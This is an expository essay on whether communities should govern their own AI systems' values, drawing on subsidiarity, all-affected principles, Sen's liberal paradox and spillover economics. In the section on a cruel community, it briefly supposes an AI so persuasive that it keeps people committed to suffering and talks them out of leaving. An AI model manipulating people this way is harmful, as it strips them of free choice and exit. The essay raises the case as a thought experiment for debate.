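# When communities should not set the values of their own AI systems: spillovers and the limits of local authority

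## Why communities might set the values of their own AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Because people disagree about values, some researchers and public officials have proposed that each community decide how AI systems behave in its own affairs, instead of accepting one standard that a developer writes for the whole world. The proposal is strongest when a community's decision affects only its own members.

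OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game discussion forum that could write its own rule against posts about cheating and give it to an AI moderator. If the moderator is too strict, it might remove an innocent question about game settings. Hardly anyone would notice except the member who asked it, who could complain, argue for a looser rule or move to another forum.

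Other choices affect people outside the community that makes them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable image-generating models that people had adapted to produce pictures of particular real individuals. Most were on one site, Civitai, and together they had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no suggestion that the women had consented, and many had labels that pointed to sexual use. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The count is based on names, tags and descriptions, so it measures how easy the models are to get, not how many pictures people made with them. Civitai's terms ban sexually explicit images of identifiable people, but the people who shared these models plainly followed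 a looser norm of their own. The women depicted had no say in that norm, and because they never belonged to the group, they cannot escape its effects by leaving.

A *value community* is a group, such as a forum, profession, congregation, town or state, that has shared norms and wants AI systems in its domain to follow them. Its *domain* is the set of decisions on which it claims the final say, and *value authority* is the right to decide which values an AI system follows there. A *spillover*, or externality in economics, is an effect, good or bad, of a community's decision on people who had no say in it and are not compensated. An *outsider* is someone affected by the decision who has no vote, voice or membership in the community that made it. A *higher authority* is any body whose authority covers both the community and the outsiders it affects, such as a platform, a model developer, a national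 government or a treaty body. *Subsidiarity* is the principle that the smallest body able to make a decision well should make it, and that larger bodies should support that body and step in only when it cannot.

### The proposal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the philosophical case for community choice in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. They argue that much alignment research rests on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on a single correct ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and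 thought faster. They compare the premise to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They suspect that researchers can likewise drop convergence and still have a workable theory of AI safety. They also doubt that the premise is true, because deep disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. For example, societies differ on whether a fair division is an equal one or should follow need, effort or rank.

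On this view an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers and would be unacceptable from a technical-support assistant, even if the same model runs both. A developer who must serve every setting with one system has to make it bland enough for the least forgiving of them. Leibo and colleagues offer four design principles in place of the single standard:

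- Contextual grounding: the system should have information about where it is operating, such as the region, the social roles of the people present and the local customs.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, "while respecting broader societal constraints".
- Continual adaptation: the system should keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
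- Polycentric governance: decisions should be spread over many overlapping centres, from individual users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopt the same four principles in *Positive Alignment*. They want users and communities to keep the power to choose which goals a system pursues.

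Someone who believes in convergence could still favour local authority because communities know their own circumstances. Rejecting convergence also removes one hope for resolving disputes between communities, since the people a norm harms can no longer expect its holders to see the error eventually. Leibo and colleagues accept this. In their account, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold a divided society together, and courts and legislatures usually have authority over all the parties to a dispute.

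In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes that each community write a *value profile*, a machine-readable statement of its preferences, rights and duties. One sample rule requires that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Users could belong to several communities and choose which profile is active where, perhaps a "Scientific Discourse" profile for a news feed and a "Family-Friendly" one for a group chat. Members who dislike the direction of a profile could fork it, meaning copy it, change it and leave with the new version. Mayer presents this as a research programme, not a working system. One suggested use is predictive policing. A police department would publish its priorities as a profile, for example with a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Residents could then check the department against its stated strategy, which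 is a real gain, but a person whom the police stop because of that profile cannot switch to another one.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, and Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford worry instead that helpful AI systems will become too entrenched to replace. Their project, Civic AI, proposes many small systems, each with a fixed purpose, a cap on its computing power and reach, and an end date. They call such a system a Kami, after the Shinto spirit of a particular river or grove. It would need new authority and local consent to widen its scope. In their example, a flood-relief assistant has a six-week licence. If a housing problem crosses the local border, the assistant passes it to a regional steward and logs the reason. In the sixth week, it hands its maps and records to the housing office and shuts down. A world of such systems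 might not stay bounded. In the LessWrong discussion *Plurality and 6pack.care*, a respondent guessed that its dynamics would look "profoundly unstable" on closer study.

### Two meanings of subsidiarity

Tang and Green call their escalation rule "subsidiarity with escalation". The term "subsidiarity" comes from Catholic social thought. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) with a chapter on AI, places subsidiarity beside the principles of the common good, solidarity and social justice. Solidarity and the common good concern what people owe to others beyond their own group, so the smaller body's claim is never the only consideration.

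Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, distinguishes two ideas called subsidiarity. The more familiar one is that a government with several tiers should leave a task to the most local tier that can do it. The European Union wrote a legal test of this kind into its treaty in 1992. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) applies the idea to digital spaces, where it would put control at the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary.

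The older idea of subsidiarity is respect for groups that have domains of their own. Da Silva traces it through Johannes Althusius, an official of Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. Althusius held that families, guilds and cities each serve needs of their members and must keep the authority to do so, and that a larger body may intrude only where those needs make it necessary. Churches, unions and universities have made similar claims against the modern state ever since. Da Silva thinks philosophers need the word "subsidiarity" only for this idea, since the choice between levels of government depends on other considerations, such as democracy.

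Suppose a congregation runs an AI assistant that answers questions about doctrine. If subsidiarity means leaving decisions to the nearest competent level, the congregation keeps control of the assistant as long as it manages it well, and loses control if a ministry of religion would do clearly better. But if subsidiarity means respect for separate domains, the ministry's skill is irrelevant because doctrine is the congregation's business. The difference between these readings grows as the higher body becomes more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers an AI system that governs at a higher tier and outperforms every local institution at nearly everything. Under a competence test, that system would gain authority over one domain after another, and only the value people place on governing themselves would count against it.

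The two ideas also treat harm to outsiders differently. Under the nearest-level idea, spillovers count directly against a body's claim to decide, because a body that ignores many of the people it affects is not deciding well. Under the separate-domains idea, spillovers have to overcome a presumption in the group's favour. Neither idea permits a group to injure outsiders, and both need a judge. Da Silva endorses the political theorist Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli's point that subsidiarity can guide a polity only after it has settled who has the final say. Towns in one country have a common government that can have the final say, but a forum with members in forty countries may have no one above it except the company that hosts it.

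### How a community can customise a system

The simplest tool is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A *deployer*, an organisation that adapts a developer's model and offers it to its own users, can use the system prompt to tell the model to avoid medical advice, use formal address or follow a congregation's teaching on marriage. This doesn't require training the model, and anyone who can write a page of clear prose can do it.

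Fine-tuning goes deeper, because the community continues the model's training on its own examples until the model's behavior changes. This used to be expensive, but low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has made it cheap. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* frozen and trains a small correction to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in *B* and eight rows in *A*, the two together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Hawkins and colleagues report that a deepfake model can be made with as few as 20 images in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. LoRA lets a small town afford an assistant in its own dialect, but it is also the technique behind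 most of the deepfake models on Civitai.

A community can also leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier to screen what people post or what the model answers. Traditionally, developers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, without giving it the policy behind the labels. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download and modify, takes a plain-language policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. When the gaming forum changes its mind about cheating, it can edit the policy without retraining the model. The larger of the two versions runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and costly to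 run over everything on a large platform.

Communities that rent a closed model have limited control over its values. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a customer can adjust how it uses the model but cannot undo the vendor's earlier alignment choices.

### Four reasons for local authority

Most versions of the argument start with fit. Communities want different things, so a *uniform rule*, one imposed on all of them, will suit some badly. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang reproduces a chart in which GPT's answers agree less with local values the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States. Local rules would close some of that gap. The economist Wallace Oates gave the argument its standard form in a theorem about local public services, but the theorem holds only without spillovers. This is because fit compares a rule only with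 the wishes of the people who live under it. When the rule also affects people elsewhere, it can match the members' wishes perfectly and still be a very bad match for the wishes of everyone affected.

Communities also know things that a distant developer does not. Leibo and colleagues note that a model often receives only the text of a request, while the people present know who is asking and why. Tang's best example is Taiwan in 2024, when AI-generated advertisements on Facebook were defrauding large numbers of people. The organisers sent 200,000 random text messages asking what to do, and 447 citizens representative of the population deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament then backed new laws unanimously, and by Tang's account the scam advertisements had gone by 2025. The citizens knew their own situation, but the harm came through a global platform and the remedy was national law, so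 the episode supports public authority over a platform at least as much as community self-rule. Tang also cites Myanmar, where Facebook's central moderation failed to stem disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya. But the military ran that disinformation, so handing the decision to the nearest government would hardly have protected anyone. Local knowledge is good evidence of how a decision affects the people the decision-makers know and listen to. A forum's moderators understand its slang, but they may know nothing about a stranger in another city whose photographs a member has collected.

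The ability to leave is supposed to discourage communities from treating their members badly, because a community that does so will shrink if members can easily go elsewhere. Mayer builds this ability in through forking, and Tang backs laws that let people carry their data from one service to another, such as Utah's Digital Choice Act. But exit protects only members. It doesn't help a woman outside the community whose face appears in a deepfake model. It may even make matters worse for her, because the members who object to what the group is doing are the most likely to leave, and those who stay will mind it less.

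The last reason is learning. Nobody knows yet which rules for AI systems work well, and a hundred communities that try different ones will find out faster than a single developer with a single rule. Leibo and colleagues describe institutions in general as tools that people developed through trial and error. For the trials to teach the right lesson, though, the costs of a bad rule have to land where someone is keeping count. If they land on outsiders, the rule looks like a success to the community that adopted it, and others copy it. Spillovers spoil the comparison too, since a neighbouring community that kept the old rule may have absorbed some of the damage from the new one. (Learning is itself a spillover, of the good kind. Communities that copy a successful rule pay nothing for the trial, so there may be too few trials.)

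All four reasons depend on effects that stay mostly inside the community. Even the gaming forum's rules affect outsiders a little. If it allowed posts on how to cheat, players who have never visited it would lose matches to people who had. A standard that permitted local authority only where outsiders feel no effect would permit almost none.

### What the proposals provide for outsiders

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that community norms affect outsiders. They mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups that lobby for rules binding on industries with other priorities, platforms that apply their content rules to billions of people, and indigenous communities that try to hold outside developers to traditional land tenure. They call these legitimate ways for groups to assert their norms. An effect on outsiders is therefore not in itself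 an objection to community customization. Whether customization is acceptable depends on the "broader societal constraints" it has to respect.

Leibo and colleagues say little about what those constraints are. The company that provides the base model would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails". Some procedural norms, and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, would hold across communities, as principles that people defend for practical reasons and not as timeless truths. Courts and legislatures would handle the remaining conflicts. Leibo and colleagues do not say how much harm is too much, or which body decides when two claim authority over the same question. Deepfake models are far less grave than war crimes, and as Hawkins and colleagues observe, the developer of an open model cannot fully prevent them, because users can fine-tune the model on their own computers. That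 leaves courts and legislatures, whose powers the essay does not discuss. Leibo and colleagues also hold that supposedly neutral principles always import assumptions from some particular moral tradition. If so, the guardrails carry the base provider's tradition, and the provider has become a higher authority without anyone having argued that it should be.

Mayer is more definite, requiring every value profile to obey a set of non-negotiable "meta-rules". These amount to a *floor*, a minimum standard that every community must meet and may exceed. They cover universal human rights, existing law on matters such as data protection and hate speech, and broadly accepted norms such as preventing direct harm and protecting minors. The meta-rules would rule out most of the deepfake models. They help less with harm that is indirect, or that is small for each person but spread over very many people.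 Mayer also lists the politics of agreeing on and enforcing the meta-rules among the unsolved problems.

The Living Library's *Civic AI* page quotes Tang and Green's aim as AI that "answers to the people it affects", in the form of many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. The owners and the people affected are the same only when there are no spillovers. For other cases, Tang and Green rely on escalation, in which a problem moves up to a regional body when the local one cannot deal with a harm to life, safety or livelihood. They acknowledge that it is harder to settle who draws the boundary of "local" and who has the authority to escalate. The trigger for escalation is also too narrow. It works for a town that lacks the means to fix a problem, but the people who shared the deepfake models could have stopped at any time, so the rule would never have taken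 the matter out of their hands.

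## Who is outside the community, and which effects on them count

Tang and Green left open who draws the boundary of "local". Most AI systems need more than one boundary, because running a system involves several decisions that affect different people. Suppose a town sets up an AI assistant that answers residents' questions, reads the emails they forward to it and issues parking fines from camera footage. Its answers mainly affect the residents who ask, but its data collection affects anyone whose email a resident might forward, and its power to issue fines affects any visitor with a car. The town has a good claim to decide the assistant's tone and a much weaker one to decide how long it keeps an outsider's email, so a single verdict on whether the town should control its AI would be wrong about one of them.

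LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI system is always aligned *for* someone. Even a transparent system that pursues its objective perfectly can serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix observes that in predictive policing, the communities the system affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it. This describes the problem well but gives no rule for deciding whose interests should count. Writers on local government have debated such rules since the 1960s.

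### Matching the decision-makers to the people affected

Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, held that the people who benefit from a public service should be the same people who pay for it and decide on it. In *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures*, the rule is that the area a policy benefits should match the boundaries of the government that runs and finances it. When the benefits reach beyond those boundaries, the government ignores the part that falls outside. Suppose a forum could run an AI filter against scam posts, which people often copy to other sites. The filter would cost the forum $100, save its members $70 and save people elsewhere $60. The forum will turn it down because it costs more than the members would save, even though the total savings would be $130.

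Taken literally, Olson's rule requires a separate government for every service with a different reach, and the town's assistant would need three. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had offered looser criteria in a 1961 study of metropolitan government. They argued that a public body should cover enough territory to control the problem it deals with. Pasadena, for example, could not clean its own air because the smog lay over much of southern California. The body should also be large enough to work efficiently and take account of everyone with a stake, and local people should be able to choose their own arrangements. These criteria conflict, and in the United States the last one usually took priority, because new cities were formed by petition and vote of the people inside the proposed boundary, while those just outside had no vote on where it ran.

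Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren also separated the official boundary of a public body from its public, meaning everyone its decisions affect, and from its political community, meaning everyone whose interests the decision-makers consider. The political community is too small when a city discharges its sewage downstream, and too large when a city of three million votes on one neighbourhood's playground. Fixing either mistake does not require moving the official boundary. The cities of southern California, for example, formed a joint district to bring in water from the Colorado River and took their disputes over shared groundwater to the state courts. This is encouraging for AI systems, because a forum can hardly change its membership for each setting of its moderation model, but it can change whose interests it considers.

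### Everyone affected, or only those who must obey

Political philosophers have tried to turn the idea into a right. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines the principle in its title as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The principle goes back to a maxim of Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he doubted it almost at once. A Latin American friend had remarked, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

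The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle goes much further than that. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out the steps of his argument. Suppose a forum has enough volunteers to build only one AI filter, for either medical rumours or leaked photographs. The first would affect patients who might read the rumours, and the second would affect people in the photographs. If only those whom the decision *actually* affects may take part, nobody can tell who they are until the forum has decided, so it has to include everyone whom either option might affect. But the volunteers could also have spent their time on something else, and the people who would have gained from that have a stake too. Goodin concluded that the principle would "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted this as an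 ideal and looked for workable approximations to it.

*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (David Owen, 2012) defends the narrower reading, on which only actual effects matter. Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. If the ideal has no boundaries, it cannot help anyone draw them. The next-largest group is not automatically the next-best choice either, because the reasons against a worldwide vote on a congregation's AI assistant may also apply to a national vote.

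Lagerspetz also objects to including people who have nothing at stake. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people and a million others also get a vote. Goodin answered that the million would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people vote on trivial interests, mistaken beliefs and old prejudices. His argument is stronger, because if every user of a large platform could vote on what a small sect's assistant says about marriage, their votes would not be random.

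The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, on which only people who must obey a decision need a say in it. Lagerspetz gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. On this view, a visitor whom the town's assistant fines has a claim, but someone whose letter was forwarded does not. The women in the deepfake models have no claim either, because the people who shared the models never ordered them to do anything. This is a serious gap, because much of the harm AI systems do to strangers involves no command.

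The all-subjected principle also covers more people than it first appears to. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that most states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism, so a great many people are subject to laws they had no part in making. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties and might work best as one part of the all-affected principle. The two principles would agree in a sealed society, such as Goodin's example of Japan shortly before Commodore Perry's arrival, where, at least in the idealised version, Japanese decisions affected and bound only people in Japan. Online communities are not sealed in this way, so the choice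 between the principles matters for their AI systems.

Both principles concern who should vote, whereas *Defining the demos* (Saunders, 2012) asks what a group may do, however it is made up. It argues that any collection of people may regulate their own affairs but may not impose negative externalities on outsiders, who need a vote only if the injury is unavoidable. This is the most useful of these positions for AI. A loan applicant has a great deal at stake in a bank's decision and can insist on fair treatment, but has no seat on the credit committee. Similarly, a community must take account of harm to outsiders, but whether to give them a vote is a separate question about remedies. Saunders's approach depends heavily on what counts as an injury, because if every effect did, no community would be allowed to do anything.

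### Members in the position of outsiders

All of this assumes that somebody knows who belongs to the community. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* objects that advocates of community control over AI rarely say which community they mean, who defines it or where it ends. Earlier champions of local self-government, such as Peter Kropotkin and Murray Bookchin, could assume that people who lived in one place formed a community. The essay adds that participants in participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and participation professionals, so an articulate minority can take over. It offers no figures, but the pattern is plausible wherever taking part takes time. Random selection helps, as in the Taiwanese assembly on scam advertisements, but it needs a population to draw from, which an open forum doesn't really have if its accounts may be duplicates or bots.

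The Cosmos Institute would rely more on bodies whose members have both knowledge and a stake, such as oncologists for AI in cancer medicine. A reader commenting beneath the essay points out that a stake can bias experts' judgment. Taxi drivers, for example, are experts on driving but also have a strong reason to declare driverless cars unsafe.

Anyone judging spillovers can partly avoid the problem of defining the community by asking who had a say in the particular decision. If twelve people attend the meeting that sets the AI moderator's rules for a forum of 40,000, nearly everyone affected had no part in the choice, so for this purpose they are close to outsiders, even if the forum calls them members.

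Most of those 40,000 can easily leave, or copy the rules and start again, but children can't. A congregation might give its families a homework assistant that refuses questions about evolution, or about people who left the faith. The child did not choose it, even if the parents did. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. Adults who disagree with their community may be nearly as stuck if leaving means losing a job, a home or a family. The Cosmos Institute credits Alexis de Tocqueville with the insight that pressure to conform can make even a decentralised community unfree.

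Members should count as outsiders only if they have neither a real voice nor a realistic way to leave. If every outvoted member counted, no majority could decide anything. Unlike most strangers, these members usually know the rules, which helps them, but the community can also punish them for complaining, which a forum can rarely do to a stranger in another city.

### Effects that count and effects that don't

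Some effects on outsiders are easy to classify. If a town's AI traffic system sends lorries down the next town's main street, the noise and accidents are physical effects. Informational effects include exposing someone's private life, spreading falsehoods about them or making pictures of them without their consent. A community can also impose a risk. If a group of hobbyists strips the safeguards from a model and shares instructions for a dangerous chemical process, its neighbours are worse off even if no accident has happened yet, as they would be if the group stored fuel unsafely. In all these cases the community has changed what happens to other people or what is likely to happen to them.

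Price effects need different treatment from other effects on outsiders. Suppose a town starts using AI to translate its documents, and the price of a translated page falls from $30 to $10. A translator in the next town loses $20 a page and may lose the business altogether. But customers save the same $20 on every page they would have bought anyway, so the loss is mostly a transfer from seller to buyer. If such losses gave outsiders a say in the decision, existing shops would also have a say in whether a cheaper competitor could open. The translator may still deserve help, such as retraining or unemployment insurance, but that is usually a matter for general social policy. Outsiders' losses should count when a community sets out to enrich itself at their expense, for example by instructing its AI purchasing assistant to reject every bid from another town. That rule protects local sellers from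 competition and leaves buyers worse off, so buyers' gains do not offset the outsiders' losses.

Mere disapproval is harder to classify. Many people who have never appeared in a deepfake are appalled that the models exist. Their distress is real, but it should be distinguished from the injury to the women depicted. One way to do this is to ask whether the distress consists only in a judgement about what other people do among themselves. That is true of someone shocked by two strangers' consensual role-play with a chatbot, but not of a woman depicted in a deepfake, who objects to what others did to her. This question is more useful than asking whether the harm depends on the person finding out, because a threatening message hurts only someone who reads it and is still plainly an injury.

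### The liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen showed why preferences about other people's lives cause so much trouble. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from an ordinary belief about personal freedom. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, Sen writes, even if most of the community is "nosey" enough to care. The famous example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people. Prude wants no one to read it, but would sooner read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, and would like even more to see Prude forced to. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) writes out both rankings:

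| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Suppose that any preference about another person's reading counts as an effect on whoever holds it. If Lewd and Prude each have a preference about whether the other reads a book, then neither has the right to decide alone whether to read it. The same problem arises for communities. Any congregation or forum could gain a claim over another's AI system just by forming an opinion about it.

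Sen's own result is stronger, because the conflict survives even when each person does get a protected domain and other preferences matter only where everyone agrees:

1. Prude decides whether Prude reads, so society ranks "no one reads it" above "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd decides whether Lewd reads, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "no one reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so society ranks it higher as well.

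The ranking is now circular, as Econlib points out, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher. Sen proved the general result that no method of social choice can handle every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous agreement, and also give at least two people one choice each that is theirs alone.

The circle disappears if each person cares only about their own reading. Prude then ranks "Prude reads it" last and is indifferent between the other two outcomes. Lewd ranks "Lewd reads it" first and is indifferent between the rest. Lewd reads the book, and neither wants a different outcome. Some followers of John Stuart Mill avoid the circle by requiring unanimity only for the choice of a code of rights and leaving alone the choices people make under that code. Under either approach, one person's preferences about another's private choices can no longer override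 those choices.

### Mill, moral offence and the pigs of California

Mill's harm principle allows power to be used over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Lagerspetz warns that anyone who relies on it needs a definition of harm that excludes nosy preferences and trivial hurts, without simply replacing people's own view of their interests with an official one. Mill excluded offence because he thought one person's annoyance at another's opinion is not on a par with the other's attachment to it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse is not on a par with the owner's wish to keep it.

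There is a serious case for counting moral offence among the effects on outsiders. An economist who measures welfare by what people would pay has no obvious reason to ignore what they would pay for moral reasons. People give money to protect forests they will never visit, and we accept that the forests are worth something to them. The British judge Patrick Devlin also argued in 1959 that a society may defend its shared morality as it defends its government. But his argument concerns a society's power over its own members, so it gives a devout town little authority over the AI systems of the town next door. The economist's argument does apply between communities, but it has a practical flaw. If offence gave a community control over others, every community would gain by being more easily offended, and offence is much easier to work up on purpose than a harm such as traffic noise.

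Some moral objections are also made on behalf of a victim. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces where they could not lie down, stand up or turn around freely, or from the offspring of those pigs. Its supporters cited the animals' welfare as well as consumers' health. California imports almost all its pork, so the pigs mostly lived elsewhere, and most of the cost of compliance would fall on producers in other states. Two of those producers' organisations sued.

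The Supreme Court ruled that effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid, according to the official summary in Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court remarked that virtually all state laws "create ripple effects beyond their borders". According to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023), all nine justices rejected a nearly automatic ban on laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. The Court mainly guards against discrimination, meaning laws that protect a state's own businesses from outside competitors. The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian farmers the same as everyone else.

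The justices agreed much less about how to weigh a moral benefit in one state against an economic cost in others. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could do it, because the two have no common measure, and that voters and legislators should. Sotomayor and Kagan thought courts could do it, but that the producers had not described a substantial enough burden. Barrett thought that they had. Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson thought both that courts could do the weighing and that the burden was substantial. The producers lost because, although six justices thought courts could weigh the two and five saw a substantial burden, only four held both views. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes extensive disagreement over which standard applies.

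Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett also declined to give judges "a roving license" to reconsider a state's law in light of any interest, economic or otherwise, that people elsewhere might have in it. On that approach, Californians may act on their moral views about what they buy, and people in Iowa cannot defeat the law merely by finding it offensive. This is close to Mill's line. A state could similarly refuse to let its schools buy a chatbot that flatters children, even if most of the expense of building a better one fell on developers elsewhere. But the match is imperfect, because California's rule substantially affects how other people run their farms. *Court upholds California animal-welfare law* (Howe, 2023) quotes Kavanaugh's complaint that the state had tried to "unilaterally impose its moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country. A buyer as large as California can change how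 many businesses elsewhere operate just by choosing what it will buy.

### Whether some spillovers are useful

The legal scholar Heather Gerken and the lawyer Ari Holtzblatt argue in *The Political Safeguards of Horizontal Federalism* (2014) that spillovers between states, which courts and scholars tend to treat as a defect in the system, can also serve democracy. People who live among like-minded neighbors can ignore how everyone else lives until a spillover forces them to see the other side's policy in operation. They then have to object, bargain or take the quarrel to a national forum.

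The pork dispute fits this argument quite well. The producers took their case to the Supreme Court, and many of them have pressed Congress for a national law. But they had trade associations, lawyers and members of Congress. The friction that Gerken and Holtzblatt value depends on people on both sides knowing what is happening and being able to respond. The women in the deepfake models are scattered, many probably don't know the models exist, and they have no way to put pressure on the people who share the models. Friction can also spread without producing agreement. Kavanaugh feared that Proposition 12 would become a blueprint for states to press their views on one another over immigration and abortion. The argument is strongest for spillovers between communities of roughly equal power, where dealing with the harm can wait the years that such bargaining takes.

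### A cruel community that harms no outsider

If harm to outsiders were the only ground for overriding a community, one sealed off from everyone else could do as it liked. In a LessWrong exchange about Tang and Green's project, a defender of local AI systems explained subsidiarity as "Bring Your Own Policy", with each community free to rewrite its own code of conduct. A commenter replied with a hypothetical community that wants to maximise suffering within its own domain. It runs assembly lines for slaughter and execution, and its AI is so persuasive that every human under its control stays committed to the project. The commenter asked whether other AI systems would be allowed to remove that AI and take over, or at least to break into its closed network to argue with the members, or to cut off its supply of critical elements and block the sunlight to its solar panels. The commenter also asked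 whether, if a difference in values is enough to justify any of this, the cruel AI could do the same to gentler communities, and two communities could go to war over whether to allow paperclips.

A bare spillover test gives the cruel community full authority. Counting outsiders' horror as a harm would reverse that verdict, but it would also mean counting the cruel community's disgust at other people's kindness, which brings back Sen's problem. The situation of the people inside is a better reason to limit the community's authority. Those on the assembly lines suffer extreme harm, and they have no real say and no way to leave. Any children among them never joined, and the adults' agreement is a product of the system whose authority is in question. An intervention on their behalf would be based on injuries to particular people, so the cruel community could not use the same argument against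 a gentle neighbour unless it could find victims there.

The case is much harder if all the members are informed adults who volunteered and are free to leave. In *On Liberty*, Mill discussed a milder case, Mormon polygamy in Utah, which he detested. He thought outsiders could send missionaries to preach against it, but could not use force as long as the community attacked no one and let dissatisfied members leave. That would permit the argument across the network and forbid the embargo. But Mill had in mind members who could form the wish to leave, and freedom to leave is worth very little if an AI can talk anyone out of that wish. Ordinary congregations also persuade their members and bring up children to agree with them, so persuasion alone can't be the test. Outsiders would need to know what the system does when a member begins to doubt, and a closed community is the least likely to let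 them find out.

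## Measuring how much harm crosses the boundary

A community has little reason to count the harm it does to its neighbours, and the neighbours have some reason to exaggerate it. Tennessee complained and sued over permits for a paper mill just upstream in North Carolina. In *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, Sigman (2005) points out that such complaints do not prove that the upstream state is neglecting people downstream, because states lobby for themselves anyway. Economists have found firmer evidence by studying polluted rivers, trafficked guns and stolen cars. None of this work concerns AI, but anyone measuring spillovers from an AI system faces the same difficulty of working out what would have happened to outsiders under a different rule.

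### Rivers and borders

The simplest test compares places near a border with places far from it. Brazilian rivers are dirtier within three kilometres of a county border than elsewhere, as one would expect if counties tolerate pollution that will soon flow into another county. But border areas may also differ in population, industry or terrain. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, Sigman's earlier study of rivers that cross national borders, had the same problem: it suggested that countries pollute more when a neighbour is downstream, but the estimates depended on whether Sigman controlled for other differences between countries.

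Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, got around the problem by studying borders that moved. Brazil had 3,991 counties in 1980 and 5,507 in 2000. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), generous federal subsidies and permissive rules encouraged districts to break away, until a 1996 constitutional amendment effectively stopped them. When a county splits, a stretch of river that used to run through its middle may end up just upstream of a border. The river is the same, but the people living downstream of that stretch now vote for a different mayor. If the water gets dirtier after the split, the new border is a likely cause.

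Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of monitoring stations, about half of which had a border change. They compared each place with itself over time, allowing for seasons, local trends, population and income. Pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% for every kilometre closer the river came to the county's downstream border, and each extra border between two stations added about 3%. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that this happened because counties, which control zoning, let more settlements grow beside the river in their downstream parts, often without proper sewers.

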